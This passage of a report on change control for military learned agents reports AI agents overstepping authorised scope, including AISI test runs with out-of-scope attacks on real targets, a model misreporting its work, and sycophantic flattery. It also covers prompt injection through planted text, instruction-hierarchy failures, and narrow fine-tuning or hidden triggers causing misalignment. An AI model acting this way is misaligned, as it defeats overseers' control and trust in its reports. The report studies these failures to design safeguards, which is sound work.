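| South | 62 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| East | 58 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| West | 60 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 240 | 43 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

West claimed self-defence in 15 of its 60 engagements, or 25%. The other three batteries did so in 12 of 180, or about 7%. At their rate, West would have made four claims. If all the batteries had the same underlying rate, West would make 15 or more of the 27 claims by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

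The difference could still have an innocent cause, so the auditor checks the sensor records. West faces the area where most drones take off, and it tracked one and a half times as many drones between 3 and 5 km as the other batteries did on average. That might explain why West made six claims instead of four, but not why it made 15. The timing is also suspicious, because West's self-defence claims rose while its engagements stayed at ten a month. It made one claim in each of the first two months, then two, then three, then four in each of the last two.

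Next, the auditor replays the recorded tracks. In nine of West's 15 self-defence claims, the drone was flying away from both the battery and the rest of the base when the gun fired, compared with one of the other batteries' 12. A departing drone might turn back, but "self-defence" is a poor description of shooting it unless the crew had other evidence of an attack. With the four late approvals and the three shots without any authority included, 16 of West's 24 shots are doubtful, compared with two of the other batteries' 19.

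Most of the 16 drones were between 3 and 5 km away. West has in effect adopted proposal A, the wider zone, without the tests it needs. The audit does not show whether 3 km is too short, though West's crew may well be right that it is. The commander should restore the limit for now and, if the crew make a good case, request the change openly. The auditor also needs to ask the crew what their officers told them, because the gun log would look the same whether they were following an informal instruction or had slipped into a bad habit.

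If West had recorded as self-defence all 22 shots it fired without prior approval, the search for missing or late approvals would have found nothing. The comparison with the other batteries and the replay of the tracks would still have exposed the problem.

### Written confirmation, read-back and a duty to query

Written confirmation lets others check a spoken order. The receiver logs the order before acting, and the person who gave it confirms it in writing within a set time, such as 30 minutes. The confirmation states which permission changes, for whom and until when. If it does not arrive, the old permission returns. Unlike an approval written afterwards, the log entry shows that the receiver claimed to have the order before acting. Such a record for the boat strike of 2 September could have supported either Hegseth's account or the newspaper's.

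However, a gun on automatic fire can do serious harm in thirty minutes. For any change that could quickly cause irreversible harm, the force should require written confirmation before the change takes effect, unless a pre-delegation already covers it. Changes that tighten permissions can take effect on a spoken order alone.

In a read-back, the receiver repeats an order so that the giver can correct it. The Patriot's director had said exactly "launchers to ready", so hearing the words repeated would not have helped him. The crews would have had to tell him that the batteries were in automatic mode and that bringing the launchers to ready would let them fire at the missile track. That takes a few seconds, but the crew must know what the system will do. Hawley doubts that Patriot training teaches them this, because it has long relied on rote drills. The system's display could supply part of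 the read-back by showing the result of an order before the crew carry it out.

A duty to query requires subordinates to ask when an order seems to exceed the written permission or when its effect is unclear. A right to ask is weaker, because a junior soldier who uses it may look timid or disloyal. The question has to reach someone who holds the authority at issue. Subordinates should also have a route outside the unit, in case the superior is the problem.

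The Army adopted part of this idea after 2003. It increased oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching Patriot crews to question how the system had classified a target. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially in situations that the crews' training had not covered. Operators are poor at staying alert through long quiet periods, and they may not have time to question a classification when a missile is approaching.

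Crews can ask most of the useful questions before an attack. For example, when the base commander says nothing is to get through again, the shift leader can ask whether he wants the crew to stop checking each target. If the commander says no, the crew know their permissions have not changed. If he says yes, he is asking for something close to automatic fire and has to submit proposal C.

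## How the permissions of learned agents change in practice

If the base commander says that nothing is to get through again, his crew can ask what he means, but a learned agent may treat the remark as an instruction and act on it within seconds. The agent's effective permissions can also change even if he says nothing, because its behaviour depends on its training, the text it receives and the tools it can reach.

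Most of the published evidence concerns agents built on language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent connects the model to tools, so that some of its output triggers actions, such as running a program or sending a message. Suppose the base adds such an agent for planning, which reads reports of drone sightings and can enter a new firing distance for the battery. Headquarters has instructed it never to set the distance above 4 km without approval.

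### Seven channels of change

The speeds and records below are typical, but products differ.

| Channel | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer, or a customer who can train the model further | Days to weeks | A new version and a training log, which do not show how behaviour changed |
| Standing instructions | Whoever runs the agent, including any employee with editing rights | Minutes | The old and new text, if the operator keeps both |
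| Tools, credentials and approval settings | Administrators, and often users | Seconds | Access logs and settings files, some of them only on the user's machine |
| Stored memory | Users, the agent itself, and anyone whose text it saves | From the next task onwards | The saved note, often without its source |
| A user's message | Any user | At once, usually until the conversation ends | The conversation log |
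| Text the agent reads while working | Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it, including an enemy | At once | A copy of the text, if the log keeps everything the agent read |
| The supplier's updates | The supplier | Hours to days, sometimes without any action by the customer | A version number or release note, though not always |

Standing instructions, often called the system prompt, are text that the operator places before every conversation. An auditor can compare two versions line by line, but cannot read the differences between two versions of a retrained model in this way.

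Stored memory can turn an exception into a rule. If headquarters approves 5 km for one night and the agent saves a note that this crew works at 5 km, it may still apply the note a week later. Text from outside the agent can have a similar effect. If someone writes in the shift log that headquarters has cleared 5 km, the agent may take this for an approval. When an attacker plants such text, it is called prompt injection, but a sergeant who misheard a call could cause the same error.

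### Why an instructed permission can fail

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's message and any documents as one sequence of text, with markers that show where each part came from. Training makes the model more likely to follow the standing instructions when the parts conflict, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will. The agent might misread the 4 km limit, apply it to one battery and not another, or follow a later message instead. It might also exceed the limit if it finds that it cannot complete its task within it.

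Even a small failure rate leads to regular breaches when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose the agent respects the limit in 999 of every 1,000 decisions that test it, and faces 100 such decisions a day. The base would average one breach every ten days, and 20 such bases would together average two a day.

With an enforced permission, the battery's own controller rejects any distance above 4 km, even if the agent misread its instructions, accepted a forged approval or learned new habits in retraining. The limit can still fail if somebody enters the wrong number in the controller, or if the agent can bypass it and command the gun directly.

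Some limits can't be checked against a simple number, so the separate mechanism that checks them has to use judgement. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has an optional "auto mode" in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

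In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not mentioned overwriting the project's shared history. Like the crew, the checker has to determine how much a vague remark permits.

### How a small training change spreads

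If the supplier retrains the planning agent only to improve the format of its reports, the base could miss other changes in the agent's behavior by testing only the reports. Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can have much broader effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model made by the American company OpenAI, by training it a little more on a small set of 6,000 examples in which the model answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user.

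They then asked it about topics unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

The researchers also trained a copy on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on security. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone did not cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions behind the answers. In another version, the insecure code appeared only when a request contained a certain trigger. That model gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present, so ordinary tests could have missed the problem.

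Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different material. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even in quite small models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

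The damage is uneven, which makes it hard to test for. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, which control how strongly each stage of training adjusts the model. No strong run learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. But the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If that holds for other models, testers could use it to decide what to test first.

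These experimenters deliberately chose harmful examples, so their percentages do not measure how often ordinary updates go wrong. But the results show that neither the size nor the subject of a training file limits what it can change.

### Whose instruction wins

At the base, headquarters writes the agent's standing instructions and the crew sends it messages, so a conflict between the two is also a conflict between central and local authority. Developers try to train an "instruction hierarchy" into their models. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the usual order, in which standing instructions take priority over a user's message, and a user's message takes priority over text returned by a tool.

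Researchers test this by giving a model two conflicting instructions. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test that runs each task once with the higher instruction alone and once with a contradictory lower instruction added. Comparing the two runs shows whether a model that fails is ranking instructions badly or cannot do the task. The test also varies the language of each instruction, which is useful for a coalition whose headquarters writes in English and whose crews write in other languages.

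In *IHEval* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Zhihan Zhang and colleagues, the best open-source model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. Results from August 2026 are still mixed. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, of eight models compared, some favoured the standing instructions, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by which channel an instruction came through. Within Gemma 4, a family of Google models, larger models gave more weight to the standing instructions.

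The study also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from this activity which instruction the model would follow. By pushing the activity in a chosen direction, they raised its compliance with the standing instructions from 13% to 53%. The ranking is therefore partly adjustable, but the model still failed to follow the higher authority nearly half the time. The experiment covered only one model and four conflicts.

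If a force uses another language model to check whether its agent respected the hierarchy, the checker can have the same weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested "judge" models, which developers use to grade other models' answers. On simple conflicts between standing instructions and a user's message, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing because they tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user. A developer who trains a model on such grades could teach it to put the user's message above its standing instructions.

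These tests have two limits. First, the conflicts in *How Language Models Choose Sides* concern format, vocabulary and style, which a program can score reliably, and the study leaves open whether its findings extend to safety-critical conflicts. A model that lets a user overrule an instruction about bullet points might still refuse to let the user overrule a firing limit. Second, the tests can differ greatly from real agent work. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that the tool tasks in *IHEval* give the model ready-made tool calls and results, so the model does not choose its own actions in an environment that changes as it works.

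### How users widen permissions by habit

Claude Code traditionally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic count. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

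In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, Anthropic changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and 110 got past both the testers and auto mode.

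Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may understate how careful people are at work. But the decline within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

Users' settings also reflect habit. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had created a rule that let the agent run any command without asking. Another 43% had rules that let it run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. These users may have thought they were approving only one tool. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. However, users look more closely at some requests. They rejected 39% of the whole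 plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. If a user did nothing, the agent could now do more without asking, although a second model checked its riskier actions. Anthropic argues that the new default is safer than the old one. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own modes, a model graded the harm, and the company was promoting its own feature.

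A more favourable reading is that users give the agent more freedom because it has earned their trust, and that they supervise it differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, so some of the extra trust was justified.

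The rise in interruptions is less reassuring than it looks, because people who approve everything automatically can't refuse a bad action beforehand and can only interrupt. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

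Both explanations are probably partly right. The experiment shows that repeated approval is a poor way to catch a rare danger, and the usage data suggest that many people instead supervise by interrupting the agent. Neither measures how many dangerous actions experienced users stop this way, which is what someone choosing between the two methods most needs to know.

### Agents that exceed their scope

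An agent can also exceed its permissions without any change to them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this during an evaluation in July 2026 that gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, identified 19 actions across 10 of those runs that were outside the scope of the test. The actions targeted real people and organisations, but AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

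| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, but this is not a failure rate for Mythos 5 in ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to test the limits of what the models could do.

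The limits were also incomplete. According to OpenAI's account, the task instructions specified the networks that the agents could attack and several out-of-scope systems, but not how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Impossible tasks may push agents to look for forbidden routes, but that is only part of the explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI now holds that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

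OpenAI tests for this problem by giving a model a difficult or impossible task and recording whether it goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, according to OpenAI's technical documentation.

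AISI's results for the same model were worse. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than its two predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. AISI stressed that these tests did not attack any real systems. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests were different and a model that scores zero on one test of scope can still fail another. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges.

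In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Internal tests had found that it sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The press accounts give no failure rates.

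The new version was better at persisting with hard tasks. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. A customer who asks a supplier for an agent that finishes more tasks may therefore get one that exceeds its limits more often, even though nobody asked for wider permissions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This matters for change control because a supervisor who relies on the agent's reports may not learn that it ran into a limit.

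### Grok's unauthorised instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to direct a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy and bypassed the review that xAI required for such edits. xAI did not name the person.

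The company promised to publish Grok's standing instructions so that outsiders could examine every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from editing the instructions without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. These measures address the failure fairly well, because the edit was short text that a reviewer or an outside reader would probably have noticed.

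Those measures did not prevent the next failure, on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that contained outdated code with unwanted instructions. One instruction was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and Grok echoed extremist posts. An instruction like that can look harmless to a reviewer, so someone has to test how the bot responds to it.

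### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update had passed the company's review, but users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a fault that researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company thinks the new signal weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Memory of earlier conversations could also make the sycophancy worse in some cases.

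The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It weighed the good results against these testers' concerns and released the update.

Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick edit limited the damage during the slower, more complete rollback.

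Afterwards, OpenAI decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It planned to add sycophancy to its standard tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. For the battery, the equivalent would be to hold back a new classifier until somebody has investigated any doubts an experienced operator has about it.

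### Applying this evidence to weapons

All of this evidence comes from civilian systems, and most of it from chatbots, coding agents and laboratory tests. None of it measures how often a weapon exceeds its permissions, so these percentages don't belong in a weapon's safety case. Some of the causes apply to weapons too, depending on what kind of learned agent the weapon contains.

The instruction-hierarchy results apply directly to the planning agent but not to the battery's classifier, which does not accept instructions or store notes and so is not affected by text in a shift log. Armed forces already use language models in roles like the planning agent's, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

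Even in a classifier, which has no opinions to become misaligned, a narrow update can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeated tuning for one setting can make a weapon perform worse in settings that it was trained for but never field-tested in. They also note that Directive 3000.09 does not specify how often a force should re-evaluate a retrained model. Their position paper gives no measured rates of such damage in fielded weapons.

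The figures on human approval could be too high or too low for a gun crew. A crew has more training than the testers in Anthropic's experiment and knows that a mistake can kill. But during a raid, requests may come faster than any programmer sees them, and Hawley found that Patriot operators struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had volunteers identify targets in simulated drone strikes. When a machine disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases, although its advice was random. The volunteers were not soldiers, but their task was much closer to a crew's work.

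AISI's test conditions were unusual, but a force could easily recreate the two that matter most, a hard task and a limit that is stated or assumed but not technically enforced. If headquarters told the planning agent to stop every drone and forgot to exclude the neighbouring battery, the agent might try to change that battery's settings too. Withholding the credentials for that battery would prevent this more reliably than adding a sentence to the instructions.

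The habit of letting an agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong transfers least well. It suits programmers because they can undo most of what a coding agent does. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents using its models were irreversible. A shot from the battery cannot be undone, so an operator who steps in after a wrong one can only prevent further ones.

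## A change-control procedure for learned agents

Before a learned agent acts, an armed force has to decide what the agent may do, because nobody can take back a wrong shot. The procedure below is one way to do that. It combines precedents from robotics, computer security and medical regulation, and no armed force appears to use all of it.

1. Keep the permissions in a register outside the model.
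2. Give each permission an owner, an approved range and a ceiling.
3. Accept only signed changes.
4. Require a second person for every widening.
5. Test the change, including behaviour that it should not affect.
6. Release it in stages.
7. Confirm that each unit has received it.
8. Let widenings expire.
9. Record the request, the decision and the result.

It applies to both learned systems at the base, the battery's classifier and the planning agent.

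### A register outside the model

The register lists the permissions in force. The agent can read it but not edit it. A separate program, the gateway, enforces the permissions by checking every action the agent attempts and blocking any that the register does not allow.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a gateway of this kind for agents that run on language models. Its rules list the tools an agent may use and the values it may enter, and it blocks any action that no rule allows. In tests against prompt injection, the gateway reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped those attacks too.

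The benchmark tasks were civilian, such as banking and booking travel, so these rates are weak evidence of how Progent would perform with a weapon. The mechanism is easier to transfer, because no language model takes part in the final check, but its gaps would transfer too. A gateway cannot stop a harmful action that the rules allow, such as setting 4 km while a friendly helicopter is 3.5 km away. Progent also does not check what an agent writes, so a planning agent could still mislead the crew into a bad decision. One way of installing Progent does not cover tools built into the agent, so the base must make sure that the gun's controller accepts settings only from the gateway.

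Somebody also has to write the rules correctly, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on this. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model translate a plain-language limit into a structured rule, which a person then reviews and corrects. They think natural language alone is too ambiguous to enforce. They leave the reliability of the translation to later work.

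Some limits cannot be applied without an estimate. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a targeting system that separates the estimates from the rules. Learned components predict what each possible attack would achieve and how much it would harm civilians. The system then applies explicit tests, which a lawyer can read, to determine which attacks are lawful. For proportionality, it divides expected civilian harm by expected military advantage and rejects the attack if the result is above a threshold, p.

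Suppose the threshold p is 0.5, and the system rates an attack at 6 for harm and 10 for advantage. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.6, so the system rejects the attack. If a supplier retrains the learned component and it now rates the harm at 4, the system accepts the same attack, although nobody has changed p. The register should therefore list the version of each learned component next to the threshold, and a new version should go through change control like any other change.

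People can at least find mistakes in explicit tests, and one of the framework's formulas seems to contain one. It is supposed to select the target that endangers fewer civilians when two targets offer a similar advantage. As printed, it also selects the second target whenever the advantages differ, however many civilians that endangers. Kwik and colleagues present the framework in a position paper and have not verified it technically.

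### Owners, ranges and ceilings

Each entry in the register lists an owner, the post whose holder is responsible for that permission. It also gives the approved range of values and a ceiling, which nobody may exceed without a fresh review of the whole system. For example, if reviewers have tested the battery up to 4 km and the agreement with the host country forbids firing beyond 5 km, the base commander may approve distances up to 4 km, and headquarters may approve distances up to the 5 km ceiling.

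Naming a post rather than a person keeps the entry valid when officers rotate. But the force then has to keep its list of post-holders current, or a departed commander could still authorise changes.

Progent can arrange rules in layers, so that a lower layer cannot permit what a higher one forbids. A headquarters could use this to set prohibitions that its bases could not override.

Ranges work well for distances but not for classifiers, because nobody can say that one trained version lies "between" two others. One possible solution comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan,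 the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

Headquarters could approve a similar plan for the classifier. The supplier could retrain it on new images of drones that are already permitted targets, and the base could install the retrained version if it passed the plan's tests. The plan would not cover a new class of drone (B) or automatic fire (C). The FDA's scheme shows that a regulator will approve updates to learned systems in advance, but not that those updates fail less often than others. Also, unlike a manufacturer, which chooses when to update its device, the base may face a new enemy drone that makes the planned tests obsolete.

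### Signed changes

A digital signature is a code that a person generates from a message using their private key. Anyone can check it, and it stops matching if a single character of the message changes. Signatures let the gateway reject a forged approval in the shift log without judging whether it sounds plausible.

South and colleagues propose a signed "delegation token" for AI agents. The token identifies both the person and the agent, and it can state what the agent may do, when that authority expires and how to check whether someone has revoked it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that agents often work through a user's own login, so outside services cannot tell whether the user or the agent acted. At the base, the planning agent should have its own identity and be able to draft changes but never sign them.

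An enemy could also record a genuine order for 5 km and resend it after headquarters has withdrawn it. Version numbers prevent this if the battery refuses any order older than the one it holds. *Provable Authority* (2026), a stricter protocol for transactions by people and agents, checks at each use that the authority is still current and issues a credential that works only once. It also reserves part of a shared limit before anyone acts. Suppose two guns share a cap of 40 shots an hour and have fired 39 between them. Without a reservation, both could register one shot left and fire, exceeding the cap.

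Much of this is ordinary practice in computer security. SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls for federal systems, includes signed software, restrictions on who may change a system, testing before a change, and keeping earlier configurations for rollback. The catalogue is good evidence that organisations can be expected to do these things, but it does not measure how many bad changes these practices prevent.

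A signature proves which key somebody used, but not that the signer understood the change, had the authority to make it, or still held the key.

### A second person for widenings

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed a "responsibility advisor" for robots that can use lethal force. The advisor is part of an architecture that also includes an "ethical governor", which blocks the robot's weapon unless the stored rules require firing and none forbids it. In such a system, adding an obligation to fire widens what the robot may do, just as removing a prohibition does, so both changes need the same control.

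Two authorised people must each send a separate message to override a prohibition on firing, and neither message may come from the robot. The person overriding the prohibition sees every rule that the shot would break and must tick each one. The system then reports the override to legal counsel. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing.

The advisor has had little testing. An experimenter played a new user in two scenarios, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. That does not show that the displays improve people's decisions. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use his architecture.

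In the published logic, a single override reverses the governor's output, whether it permits or forbids firing. If an operator uses the override to stop a permitted shot and leaves it on, it would allow the next shot the governor forbids. The two-person rule is meant to guard against this, but a stop switch that can only block firing is safer.

A second approval helps only if the approvers judge separately. If each misses 20% of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, 4% get past both. If the second approver trusts the first, 20% still get through. The second approver should therefore work in another office and see the test results directly. NIST, which lists dual authorisation as an optional control in its catalogue, suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder.

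In Progent's results on AgentDojo, most of the reduction in successful attacks came from starting with few permissions. A narrow set of initial rules with no later changes cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. The 1.0% figure came from a setting that accepted every widening automatically. Human review of the initial rules and every widening brought the rate to zero.

Approvers also have to know which changes widen an agent's permissions. Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules allow any action that the old ones did not. A change that allows one new action counts as a widening, even if it forbids ten others. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval, which should reduce what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", the habit of approving requests without reading them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns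 that malicious text could make Progent relax its own rules, but the warning seems to apply to a version without the solver's check.

A solver can compare written rules but not two trained classifiers, so the force should treat every new version of a learned component as a widening of the system's permissions.

### When tightening does harm

Armed forces generally let more people tighten a permission than widen it. Progent similarly applies tightening changes automatically, because they only remove permissions. This makes sense for an office assistant, which at worst leaves a task unfinished if it loses a permission. But if somebody blocks an air defence gun from firing, the base may lose its helicopters. The Department of Defense likewise explains in Directive 3000.09 that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

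An enemy who can forge an order to tighten permissions can switch off a defence without attacking it. Progent's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only stops permissions from growing. A frightened soldier can do the same damage by shutting down every gun after a near miss. In the earlier example of heavy raids, the base lost 0.2 helicopters an hour while it waited for a better rule. Even at that rate, it would lose an average of 0.05 helicopters during a needless 15-minute stop, and 2.4 during one that nobody noticed for 12 hours.

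The rule that anyone may tighten therefore needs some exceptions:

- Anyone in the crew may stop the gun at once with a physical switch. The switch sets off an alarm, and after 15 minutes the gun returns to operator-approved fire unless the shift leader extends the stop.
- A tightening that arrives over a network needs a signature, as a widening does.
- Each permission has a floor, such as operator-approved fire within 1 km. Going below it from a distance takes two signatures.
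- The owner alone may restore the previous value, unless the tightening followed a fault. In that case the repair has to pass its tests first.

Without the last rule, one person could impose a limit in a second and two people might need hours to remove it.

Tightening one limit may also push an agent towards another harmful action. When Progent blocks an action, its default message tells the agent to try other tools or values and continue with the task. That helps an assistant finish a summary, but a planning agent that the gateway stops from extending the zone might turn up a jammer that also disrupts ambulance radios. The gateway at the base should instead tell the agent to stop and report. Before release, testers should give the agent its normal tasks with the new limit in place and see what it does instead.

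### How many trials a test needs

The 3/n rule for interim approvals comes from a short calculation. Suppose the gun wrongly fires at a fraction p of the harmless objects it meets. If the encounters are independent, the chance that n of them pass without a wrong shot is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one trial fails and about 6.3/n if two fail.

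A gun that just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true error rate of about 1 in 28,000. A supplier may adjust the classifier after each failure and try again. If ten versions each have a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Testers should use fresh cases for each version and record every failed attempt.

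The trials must also be independent. Three thousand images from 60 flights of gulls may be worth little more than 60 trials, which would give a bound of 5%. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 3,000 clean trials are split evenly between five kinds of weather, the bound for fog is 0.5%, because only 600 of them took place in fog. The test may not cover some conditions at all, such as an enemy painting a drone to look like a bird.

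Testers can afford thousands of trials by replaying recorded sensor tracks. Some live firing is still necessary because replays cannot show whether the gun jams, where its rounds land or how quickly the operator reacts.

### Behaviour that the change should not affect

Retraining an agent for one purpose can alter unrelated behaviour, so testing only the intended improvement is not enough. The errors can also become more dangerous while the overall error rate stays the same. For example, the old and new versions of a classifier may each mislabel one harmless object in 1,000, but the old version mistakes gulls for drones and the new version mistakes air ambulances for drones.

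Testers can find changes in an agent's behavior by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and reviewing every disagreement. If the versions disagree on 40 of 10,000 tracks, an experienced operator can review those 40 in an afternoon, whereas nobody would carefully review all 10,000. Cases that both versions get wrong will not appear among the disagreements, so the testers also need the correct label for each track.

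For the planning agent, the fixed tests should include an impossible task, a forged approval in the shift log, and a crew message that contradicts headquarters. The testers should run these tests after every retraining. They should keep some cases secret from the supplier, which might otherwise train the agent to pass them.

Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, Directive 3000.09 also requires officials to verify that the force can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A force that discovers a fault in an afternoon but needs a month to replace the classifier will have to rely on tighter permissions in the meantime.

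### Release, receipt and record

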